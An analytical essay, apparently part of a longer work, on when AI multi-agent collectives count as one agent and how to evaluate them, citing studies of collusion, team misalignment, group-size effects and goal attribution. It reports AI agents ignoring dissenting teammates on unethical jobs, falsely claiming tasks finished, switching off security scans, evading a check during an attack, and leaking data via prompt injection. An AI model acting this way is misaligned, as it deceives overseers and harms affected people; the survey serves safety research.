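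The forecasters' definition is more selective. If someone deleted the product documentation that the pipeline's checker relies on, a system that was trying to produce good replies would look for the facts elsewhere, but a fixed pipeline might just send drafts back and forth until it reached its limit. The developer's list of steps predicts this better than any goal does. In a peer network, the test is whether the remaining agents take over a lost member's work even when this doesn't help with their own tasks. In the market, each trader's pursuit of profit usually explains the prices. If the trading agents began to keep prices high together, treating them as a single seller might predict their behaviour better. Of the three definitions, this one is the closest to List's own argument for group agency.

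Corporations easily meet the courts' definition, but AI collectives mostly don't. The company running the pipeline already has an address and money, so counting the pipeline as a second agent would give a claimant nothing more to sue. A peer network may vanish when its members' runs end. The law could change this by creating a new status, such as the "algorithmic corporation" that *How to Count AIs* proposes, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and be sued, and its acts would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have reason to share the certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, because others might waste or steal the corporation's assets. Badly run corporations would lose their resources and disappear, and the survivors would tend to become units with coherent goals. If this theory is right, classifying a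 collective as one agent for a court could gradually make it one agent for a forecaster too, so a drafter who wants separate answers can't assume they will stay separate.

Fourie's classification of agency also gives an odd result for AI collectives. It divides agency into legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which makes eight combinations. Legal, collective, non-human agency is a conventional category because it includes corporations, while legal agency for a single AI system is controversial. Taken literally, the scheme would place a swarm with legal agency in a more familiar category than any of its members. That category is familiar because the law has long let corporations own property, make contracts and be sued. A swarm does not gain these powers just by having many members.

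### Objections to separate answers

Haslanger anticipates the complaint that revising a concept changes the subject. If someone asks whether a swarm is an agent and is told that it is a convenient unit of evaluation, their question hasn't been answered. Haslanger replies that ordinary concepts are often too vague to fix the subject precisely, so there is room to reshape them. A new meaning can keep the old word if it still serves the word's central functions, such as helping to explain the core cases people already used it for. The politics of the change, including its unintended effects, must also be acceptable. The forecasters' definition still serves the word's central functions because it picks out things that pursue goals, but the testers' definition doesn't, because it includes every market whose members interact in ways that matter.

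Some philosophers think that a word as general as "agent" shouldn't be redesigned. Van de Poel argues in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts* that we can design specific concepts, but that designing generic ones is problematic, partly because they have no clearly defined function. "Agent" looks generic, because chemists, spies and estate agents all use it.

This is a good reason to split the word "agent" into narrower terms instead of revising it. Evaluators could write about a "unit of evaluation", forecasters about a "group agent", and legislators about an "answerable entity". Some rules need none of these terms. For example, a rule could require developers to test together any agents that can write to the same store, without defining what an agent is. The drawback of splitting the word is that people in different professions may stop noticing that they are discussing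 the same system. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues for one explicit concept of agency in software, including an agent's budget, authority and oversight, partly to give different engineering frameworks a common target. Engineers could keep that shared concept for building single agents, while reports on collectives use the narrower terms.

Mixed answers about whether a group is one agent are consistent if they answer different questions. Fourie points out that children are legal persons who can hold rights and duties, though they generally can't make contracts as adults do, and nobody thinks this makes the law contradict itself. Similarly, the agents on the message board can be one unit of evaluation, because the trouble arose through communication that testing each agent alone would have missed. It can still be doubtful that they are a group agent,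 because each had its own reasons to join, and they can fail to be an answerable entity, because they had no assets or lasting address.

Leibo and colleagues offer a more radical defence. They refuse to treat personhood as a matter of truth at all, and judge each status by such things as its consequences. They therefore deny that their view is relativism, since they don't claim that personhood is true relative to one context and false relative to another. That may satisfy a legislator choosing a rule, but an investigator still has to say truthfully what happened.

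The objection is stronger where one decision depends on another. If evaluators certify agents one by one and a court later holds the whole network responsible, nobody will have tested the network as a whole. A court that fines a network to deter it is relying on the forecaster's view that the network responds to incentives. Decision-makers who classify separately therefore need a shared record of the facts, and each should say which earlier findings it relies on.

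The most practical objection is that interested parties will choose whichever answer suits them. A developer could tell evaluators that its agents are separate, to keep the tests small, and later tell a court that the collective acted as an agent in its own right. *How to Count AIs* warns that people who make or use AIs will generally prefer not to have harmful acts traced to them, and that starting another copy of a model is far easier than setting up a shell company. Using a single answer for all purposes wouldn't remove this incentive, and might strengthen it, because one favourable ruling would then apply to every purpose.

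Rule-makers can make such opportunism harder by deciding, before any incident, how each term is defined and who applies the definition. They can also hold parties to their earlier factual claims. A developer that assured evaluators its agents couldn't communicate would then have to explain the contradiction before telling a court that they conspired. Leibo and colleagues suggest that new agents could inherit the reputation of the agents that created them, to stop sanctioned agents from evading sanctions by creating copies.

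None of this works unless the software keeps suitable records. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* warns that early conventions become embedded in interfaces and protocols, and that adding authority or provenance later is far harder than designing them in. If permissions exist only as wording in a prompt, and an agent's memory doesn't record where its contents came from, an investigator may not be able to establish who authorised an action, however carefully "agent" is defined.

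## Choosing what to evaluate: each agent or the whole

An evaluation can test a model, one agent or a whole collective. Testing one agent at a time takes few resources, is easy to repeat and makes it clear which agent caused a failure. It is still the norm, and researchers who do examine groups use one fixed size, as Quadir notes in announcing a study of group size for City St George's, University of London. But people who deploy a collective need to know whether the whole collective is safe, and it may not be even if every member passes.

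### How safe agents can make an unsafe group

One reason to evaluate the whole group is that its agents' capabilities combine. An agent that holds private data, reads untrusted web pages and can write to outsiders is dangerous because a malicious page could instruct it to leak the data. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) advises against giving one agent all three capabilities. If a company instead gives each capability to a different agent, each would pass a check of its own permissions, but the group could still leak the data if the agents can message one another.

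*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. It also gives a reason not to expect any test, of one agent or many, to guarantee safety. An agent could run some program and, if the program ever finishes, start a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the program will finish, and no algorithm can do that for every program. When memory and running time are limited, such an algorithm exists, but it may take impractically long. These results concern the worst case, so an evaluator may still be able to verify a particular simple pipeline.

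Errors also spread between agents. In ordinary software, the interface between two components is a fixed specification that a tester can check. Between agents, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out, the interface is whatever the first agent writes. An agent tested alone may therefore never have seen the kind of input it will get from other agents, and an error can seem more credible each time an agent relays it. Sometimes the group fails even though no agent makes an error. In the paper's example, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is valid, but they assume different timelines, so the fault appears only when someone combines them.

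Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by what the agents want and whether we want them to cooperate:

- In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to act together to achieve it.
- In conflict, agents have different goals and fail to cooperate, so they end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none.
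- In collusion, agents cooperate where we want them to compete, for instance by keeping prices high.

To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Each rule works well where everyone follows it. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. As an example of conflict, the researchers cite the GovSim benchmark, in which agents share a resource such as a lake full of fish. Even the most advanced models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

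Collusion is particularly hard to find by testing agents one at a time, because an agent alone has nobody to collude with. An evaluator has to supply a partner and a reason to cooperate with it. A test for miscoordination instead needs agents that learned different conventions, so one group test is unlikely to cover all three failures.

### The same model alone and in a team

The clearest way to see what a group adds is to give the same task to a single agent and to a team running the same model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, did this with two software tasks and ten consulting jobs based on real US enforcement cases. One job was to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than single agents on business goals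 but lower on ethics. When some agents in a team objected to a job, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Single agents also refused more jobs outright, but excluding refusals still left about 78% of the ethics gap in the consulting jobs.

The gap depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished in the consulting jobs and one software task but stayed the same size in the other software task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, although one scored low on ethics even when working alone and the other struggled with the mechanics of teamwork.

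*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed up the software tasks by testing five Claude models, each as a single agent and as a team of nine, with a project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, it was only about one point lower. In the other task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. So neither a model's score as a single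 agent nor its team's score on another task would have predicted how the team behaved.

The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been that each coder looked after its own module. Teams ran the assembled program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed fewer of the missed cases, and were less likely to try to fix those they noticed. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the single agent's advantage, though they explain the gap in the news task less well. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most effective change was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. An evaluator should therefore count the division of roles as part of the system, because a team of nine agents that passes with a safety lead might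 fail without one.

Groups don't always behave badly. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards for what a collective achieves, which might lead it to put the group's success first. In the paper's safety tests, no agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. The underlying model was well behind the frontier, so this is weak evidence about stronger models.

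### Why group size matters

A developer may test a team of five agents and then deploy five hundred. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025; published in PNAS in August 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues varied the number of agents and kept the task fixed. In their "naming game", two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and doesn't know that it belongs to a group.

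The experiments used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words, and every agent in a group ran the same model. Because running a very large group of live models would have cost too much, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, and simulated agents from these probabilities. Smaller experiments with live models closely matched the simulations. The baseline was 1,000 runs with 24 agents, and the largest simulations had a million agents.

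Groups sometimes strengthened a preference the agents already had, sometimes formed one that none of them had, and sometimes reversed an existing one. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". An evaluator who tested one agent and then a group of five would have missed the reversal.

As groups grew, the outcome became more predictable, and past a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. In a small group, a few lucky matches early on can carry either word to victory. In a large group such accidents average out, and what remains is how the model tends to respond to its recent encounters. For an infinitely large group, the researchers describe this with the equation

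dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting one with memory j. The first term counts agents losing memory k, and the second counts agents acquiring it. The group can settle where the two terms balance, which usually means that every agent remembers only one word.

Evaluators should test a range of group sizes. Adding agents past the critical size doesn't change the outcome, so the range has an upper limit, but nobody knows that limit in advance. The study's "bias" is a mismatch between what the agents prefer and what the group chooses in a game with no real-world stakes, so it doesn't show that large groups are dangerous. It also didn't test groups that mix models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) is more relevant to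 safety. It studied groups of 20 to 500 agents that influence each other's opinions. The majority's influence stayed about the same or grew with group size, and larger groups were probably at least as susceptible to collective misalignment as groups of 50.

### A rare failure among 1,200 agents

Numbers matter even if the agents never interact. Suppose that each run of an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of starting a harmful project. The chance that at least one of n runs does so is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ:

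| Number of runs | Chance that at least one starts a harmful project |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 9.5% |
| 1,200 | About 70% |
| 3,000 | About 95% |

A developer who tests a single agent 100 times will therefore probably see no failures, but will probably have an incident after deploying 1,200 agents. A hundred clean tests are weak evidence in any case, since an agent with a 3% failure rate would pass all of them about one time in twenty.

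This is a reason to test at scale whether or not the 1,200 agents form a group agent. The same arithmetic applies to 1,200 cars with a rare brake fault. The evaluator doesn't need to connect the agents to find the failure, because 1,200 separate runs would reveal it just as often. Connecting them shows what happens after one agent starts a harmful project. The project may die out, or other agents may join it, as hundreds did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

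Real agents are unlikely to be fully independent. Copies of one model in similar situations may fail together, which makes it more likely that no agent fails, but also that many do at once. The chance of failure also varies between tasks. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for this by estimating how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour and extrapolating from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Their method can reduce the testing needed at scale, but it covers queries to a single model, not interactions between agents.

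### How to draw the boundary

An evaluator who decides to test a collective still has to decide what to include in it, which depends partly on the failure being studied. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) distinguishes local interactions, in which behaviour can drift as agents respond to each other, from network effects such as coalitions and population effects such as cascades. Two agents may be enough to study local interactions, but studying a cascade requires a larger group.

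The next step is to trace the links between the agents. Five kinds matter most:

| Link | What to look for | When to test the linked agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Files, databases and notes that outlast a run | One agent can act on what another wrote |
| Channels | Messages, tickets, email and anything agents could use to improvise a channel | A message can change what its recipient does |
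| Permissions | Credentials, accounts and the power to start other agents | Together they can do something that none can do alone |
| Orchestration | Who divides, approves and combines the work | The result depends on how this happens |
| Common model weights | Agents that run the same model or close relatives | Not for this reason alone |

Unlike the other four, common weights don't carry anything from one agent to another. But they make agents likely to fail in the same way, so a reviewer that runs the same model as the author is a poor independent check.

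Evaluators must then decide where one unit ends and the next begins. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) proposes a rule for test runs that also works for agents. Evaluators should count two runs separately only if they have blocked each relevant route between the runs or shown that the route can't change either run's conditions or result. Otherwise, they should model the connection or treat the runs as one larger unit.

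Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment shows why a fresh start for each run isn't enough to keep runs from affecting each other. One run asked an online service to change a stored value, and the change took effect only after the next run had begun. When the runs shared the service's storage, the first run changed the second one's score in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when each run had its own storage, or when the testers waited for the change and then checked that they had reset the value. The delays were deliberate, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. But it does occur in practice. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that an agent in one of its cyber tests left instructions and files that later runs found and used.

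Suppose a company has five coding agents and a reviewing agent that share a code repository. A supplier's agent sends them tickets, and a sales assistant runs on the same model but can't reach the repository, the tickets or the coders' accounts. The five coders, the reviewer, the repository and the ticket queue belong in one test. The sales assistant can be tested separately. The company can't bring the supplier's agent into its laboratory, so it should set the test's boundary at the ticket queue and feed in a wide range of tickets, including malicious ones. If someone later gives the sales assistant access to the repository, the boundary has to expand to include it.

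### A wide or a narrow boundary

Evaluating the whole group catches failures that pass between agents, so it is the safer choice when the links between them are poorly understood. But a failed test may not show what to repair. If nine agents produce a bad sepsis program, someone still has to find out whether the manager, a coder or the division of work was at fault.

Hyland and colleagues argue for building systems in which narrow boundaries are reliable. They would give each agent limited abilities and permissions, fix the kinds of input and output it may exchange, and keep records of where information came from. Engineers could then trace a failure to the part that caused it and repair that part without disturbing the rest. An orchestrator with access to every tool and all the information would make the system depend on one powerful agent again, so they want orchestrators to have limits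 too.

This is a proposal for research. The evidence from teams shows one of its risks, since the coders who let sepsis cases through were keeping to their assigned parts. Limits on agents make narrow tests more informative only if someone also checks the assembled system. It makes sense to start with a wide boundary and narrow it where enforced limits, not just prompt instructions, cut a link. Tests of single agents then help explain failures that the wider test found.

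### What whole-system tests miss

Evaluators can't test every version of a collective. If each of ten agents can run one of three models, there are 59,049 combinations, even if the roles, tools and channels stay fixed. Outcomes also differ between identical runs, so each combination needs several runs. Evaluators can test a sample instead. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting organisations of 3 to 16 agents and found that the gap between teams and single agents didn't depend strongly on how a team was organised. But variation between runs can hide small effects. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* cites a finding that, for seven of ten recent ways of coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than this variation.

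The tools have also been tested on groups that are small compared with the collectives. *MASEval* (2026) presents a system for evaluating groups of agents and tests it with up to five, while Flint and colleagues found some thresholds in the thousands.

Some collectives don't exist until after deployment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments that nobody governs as a whole. An organisation that controls the whole system can assemble it in a laboratory. In an open environment, a developer can only test its agent against stand-ins for the unfamiliar agents it may meet, and watch what happens after release.

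A collective's test results can become outdated even if its members stay the same. An agent that keeps notes from month to month may come to behave differently without a software update, so requiring new tests only after updates would leave that change untested. New members, new permissions and accumulated memory should all prompt a retest.

Finally, a test may not reflect the real environment. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, chat channels and control of their own virtual machines, and let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise, so evaluators need to inspect the system itself as well as what the agents write. But people prompted most of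 what these agents did, and scheduled tasks often failed to run, so the study may understate what more independent agents would do. It was also designed to find failures, so it doesn't measure how often they occur.

Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more as confidence grows. They also suggest deliberately introducing faults, such as removing a sub-agent or corrupting its output, to see whether the group contains the fault or makes it worse. They still expect a wide gap between tests and deployment. Giving the agents real accounts and internet access during tests could narrow that gap, but it is also risky, since the attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

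## Testing whether the whole has a goal of its own

Tests of a whole collective show how it behaves in the conditions the testers chose. Knowing whether the collective has a goal helps predict what it will do in other conditions. Suppose a group of coding agents keeps switching off a slow security scan. If each agent only wants to finish its own work sooner, making the scan faster will probably end the problem. If keeping the scan off has become a goal of the group, the agents will look for a new way to keep it off whenever someone blocks the old one, and even agents that the scan doesn't slow down will join in.

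### Goals as predictions

Most formal work on this question starts from Dennett's idea that we may attribute beliefs and goals to a thing when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Jan Kulveit uses this as a working test for collectives in *Hierarchical Agency*. A company usually passes because its strategy helps us predict what it will do next, while a random crowd fails because we can predict its behaviour better by studying the people in it and the physics of crowds. Kulveit is most interested in cases where it is useful to treat both the whole and its members as agents, possibly in conflict, and thinks the field lacks adequate mathematics for these cases.

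A goal can fit a group's past behaviour without the group having that goal. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does what something trying to block the pipe would do. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) contrast the rock with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. The firm would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would do nothing if the pipe became wider. They therefore define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way.

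Their simplest example is a mouse on ice in the middle of three squares. It moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, so the mouse has a 70% chance of getting it by going right and a 30% chance by going left. If experimenters reverse the odds, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left, but only if it can find out about the change, for instance over repeated trials. If they move the cheese once, without warning, and the mouse goes right as usual, that isn't evidence that it doesn't want cheese.

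### From many agents to one

Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond extend this approach to groups in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They start with a causal game, a diagram that shows who decides what, which events depend on those decisions, and what each agent wants. Every variable has a mechanism, a rule that sets its value from its inputs. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy. Experimenters can change other mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is, and see whether the policy changes in response.

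They then need a standard of rationality, and mostly use best response. A policy π is a best response if no other policy would give the agent a higher expected utility, holding fixed the rest of the system, including the other agents' policies:

π ∈ argmax E[U | π′, c], taken over all policies π′

U is the agent's utility function, which gives each outcome a score, and c describes the rest of the system. Something counts as an agent with utility U if its policy is a best response whatever c is. When every agent's policy is a best response to the others', the group is in a Nash equilibrium.

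This definition is too broad, because a utility function that scores every outcome the same fits any policy, including the rock's. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the rest of the system. Taking different actions is not enough, since an agent that always returns faulty drafts and passes good ones is following the same policy throughout.

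The non-triviality condition excludes the rock, but a system that changed its policy haphazardly would still pass if it were assigned the same constant utility. So an investigator also has to name a goal that some possible behaviour would contradict.

The last step is abstraction, which replaces a detailed model of many agents with a simple model that has fewer. The modeller decides which detailed variables make up each simple one, how to translate their values (τ), and how to translate changes to the system (ω). The simple model is valid if two procedures give the same result. In one, we make a change y to the detailed model, let all the agents respond, and translate the outcome. In the other, we translate the change first, make it in the simple model, and see what happens there. In symbols,

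P(τ(V) | y) = P(V* | ω(y))

where V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the simple ones. The two sides must match for every change that the translation covers, and also when nobody changes anything. If the valid simple model has one agent where the detailed model had several, and that agent best-responds to some utility function, the group is a collective agent and the function describes its goal.

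### The actor-critic example

Actor-critic algorithms are a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action would bring. Neither part is maximising reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action the actor chose, and the critic's utility is higher the closer its prediction is to the actual reward.

Suppose action A leads to a sunny state 30% of the time and action B does so 90% of the time. The reward arrives 80% of the time in the sunny state and 20% of the time otherwise. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for A and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for B, so the actor chooses B. If we swap the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.62 for A and 0.26 for B, and the actor switches to A.

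A single agent that maximised reward would also have chosen B and then A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for all values of these probabilities, so a model with one reward-maximising agent and no critic is a valid abstraction of the pair. Their proof supplies the argument missing from Kenton and colleagues, who had suggested the one-agent model as an alternative. A standard way of reading incentives off such diagrams implies that the whole system has an incentive to influence the state of the world, because the state determines the reward, but that neither the actor nor the critic does. An evaluator who examined only the parts would miss this incentive. The proof assumes an accurate critic, however, and with a poor one the system would pursue whatever the critic overrates.

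Conversely, agents that share a goal can fail to form a single agent. Imagine two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. Modelling the stuck pair as one agent therefore gives a false prediction, even though each member has the same goal as that single agent. The model becomes valid if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Agents that can message each other might well do this, so letting them communicate could make them a collective agent.

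### Five countries and 1,000 voters

Jørgensen and colleagues tried their method on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Each citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. They then reduced citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form.

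They compared three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting worthwhile, and the country chooses the level that maximises the sum of their utilities. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under a random dictator, the country follows the preferences of one randomly chosen citizen.

The researchers trained a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences. They used 1,000 sets of changes for training and 500 more for testing. The baseline always predicted that pollution levels would stay the same.

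| Voting mechanism | Baseline error | Error when treating countries as agents | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

The errors are averages over the tests, summed across the five countries. They show that a one-agent model of a country can be accurate under some voting rules and useless under others, even with the same citizens.

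The two successes are weaker evidence of group goals than they look. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form as the one assumed for countries, so Jørgensen and colleagues knew beforehand that a country using VCG is exactly one agent. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect learning. Median voting is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that the model would work. But the network could give each country new preferences after every change, and for any five pollution levels there are preferences that produce exactly those levels. A good fit therefore shows mainly that pollution depends on citizens' preferences in a way the network can learn. The baseline is also easy to beat, since it ignores the changes. A harder test would be to work out a country's preferences from some of the changes, hold them fixed, and predict how the country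 reacts when only other countries change.

With a random dictator, even a perfect forecast of the average outcome would often be far off, so the baseline error is also high. The failure fits the intuition that a country ruled by lottery has no stable goal, but it doesn't rule out a one-agent model.

A reply to Kulveit's post uses a simpler case to show why randomness is hard to explain by a group goal. Two players each flip a coin to choose heads or tails. Each may have good reason to do this if it thinks the other would otherwise guess its choice. But a single agent controlling both coins would have nobody to outwit, so no goal would make flipping them better than every alternative.

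The simulation contains no AI agents, and Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that puts simplicity before realism.

### When the members cannot adapt

Proposition 16 in the same paper gives two conditions that together rule out a group being a non-trivial agent in any strong abstraction. An abstraction is strong if every change one could make in the simple model corresponds to a change in the detailed one. The first condition is that each member follows the same rule however the rest of the system works. The second is that the simple model keeps all the different inputs to the group's decision distinct.

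The condition about inputs is there because a coarse description can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a program sends urgent tickets to one agent and all others to a second agent. If a model records only that a ticket arrived, the program will seem to change its policy when more urgent tickets come in, although its rule is the same.

The proposition clearly covers a pipeline of ordinary programs with fixed rules. Whether it covers language models depends on what counts as the rule. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so if the rule is the weights, no agent adapts. But if the rule is the agent's plan, the agent adapts whenever it makes a new one, for example after reading that a route has closed. Plans are the more useful choice for predicting how a group will respond during a run, and on that reading the proposition will rarely apply to capable agents.

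This limits the proposition's value for safety. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could help show that AI agents in a debate are not secretly working together. But good debaters respond to each other's arguments and strategies, so they don't meet the first condition. The proposition also can't show that a group has a goal of its own, because members that adapt may form a collective agent or may just be many adaptable agents.

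### A related test on language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether groups of language models are more than collections of individuals. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted to "too high" in the same way, the total would swing back and forth, so they needed to behave differently from one another.

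One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group and its members predict what the group will do next:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error (its distance from the target), Xₖ is agent k's contribution, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the members' contributions do, even when the information from each is added up. Riedl also checked whether the effects were larger than those in data shuffled to break the links between agents.

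The main experiment tested 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Groups showed signs of synergy, meaning information that agents provide only jointly, under all three prompts. But only the groups told to think about the others settled into stable coordination directed at the target. Overall success rates did not differ significantly. Because one added instruction changed how integrated the groups were, a collective found to be a mere aggregate under one prompt may not be one under another.

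The test is less useful for a single incident, where an investigator often has only one group to study. Only about 3.5% of the groups showed a statistically significant result on the group-level measure taken alone, and the strong evidence came from combining hundreds of groups. Riedl also points out that synergy can arise in systems as simple as the spread of a contagion, so finding synergy does not establish that a group has a goal. Every agent in this experiment had received the same goal in its instructions, so the measure could show only how well the agents combined to pursue it.

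### Whether there is a goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no test can measure goals objectively. A test shows how well a model fits a system, and several models may fit equally well. For example, a mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for it may look the same as one wandering at random.

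They add that groups are especially hard to model. When two mice watch each other, what each one does depends on what it thinks the other will do. If one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

It is also hard to identify a system's goal by inspecting its internals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Their networks were far simpler than a language model, so this result may be weak evidence about modern methods for reading a model's internal states. But even if those methods work, a group's goal might not be stored inside any one member.

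Much of the objection is right, but an investigator seldom needs to find the one true goal. It is usually enough to test whether a particular group goal predicts the group's behavior better than particular alternatives. An experiment can distinguish "keep the scan off" from "finish work sooner" if the two goals lead to different predictions about how the group would respond to something an operator might do. If they lead to the same predictions in every such case, the operator can ignore the difference.

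*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says that experiments can fully identify a goal only under strong assumptions, namely that the observer sees everything and can design new environments, and that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to those environments. Real collectives won't meet all of these assumptions. The paper also recommends judging an agent's behaviour against its beliefs as well as the facts. For example, the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face spent days trying to get past a check that probably didn't exist. Judged against the facts, this was a waste of time, but it made sense given what they believed.

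### Two stricter tests

Pettit's test in *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2023) requires evidence that the group deals with other agents, so predicting its behavior successfully would not be enough. The group must have a voice, be able to make commitments, and pursue its purposes flexibly, and its members must go along with it. An investigator could test for commitment by asking the group to promise something, such as leaving the scan on for a week, and then replacing some of its members. If the new members keep the promise because the group made it, that is evidence for a group agent in Pettit's sense.

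This test is useful to courts and anyone who wants to make agreements with a collective. It is less useful to safety evaluators, because a group that colludes in secret has strong reasons not to speak as a group. The test can also give false positives. A customer-support system speaks as a single party and makes promises, but the commitments may belong entirely to the company that runs it.

Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, instead starts by asking what makes a group one thing rather than several. The answer comes from enactivism, which models agency on living organisms. A group is an individual if its processes sustain one another, as a plant's roots, stems and leaves do (operational closure), and if each would stop or run down without the others (precariousness). Things that the group needs but doesn't sustain, like sunlight for a plant, belong to its environment.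 To be an agent, the individual must also act on its environment according to goals or norms.

By this standard, two people who agree to paint their house together are not a group agent, because one can carry on painting if the other is injured. They could become a group agent by starting a firm in which one finds customers and the other paints, since neither job can continue for long without the other. A university easily meets the standard, and so does a line of bathers who link up to rescue a swimmer, although List and Pettit deny that such a line is an agent. Members don't need to know or share the group's goal, and some or all of them can be machines.

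The test gives unexpected results for AI collectives. A drafting agent and a checking agent in a fixed pipeline depend on each other, so they may count as one individual even if the pipeline fails the predictive test because it never adapts. Sixteen agents that write software in parallel seem more like the house painters, since the rest can carry on if one stops. The agents on the message board in July 2026 probably fail this test too, because each had its own task to return to. OpenAI started all their runs, but that doesn't settle whether they were one individual, since its role could be like the sun's.

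Lewis-Martin admits that the difference between passing and failing is small. If one bather declines to join in, the rescue line is only shorter, much as the painting goes more slowly with one painter. Mutual dependence helps predict what a collective will do mainly by suggesting which members an operator would have to remove to stop it.

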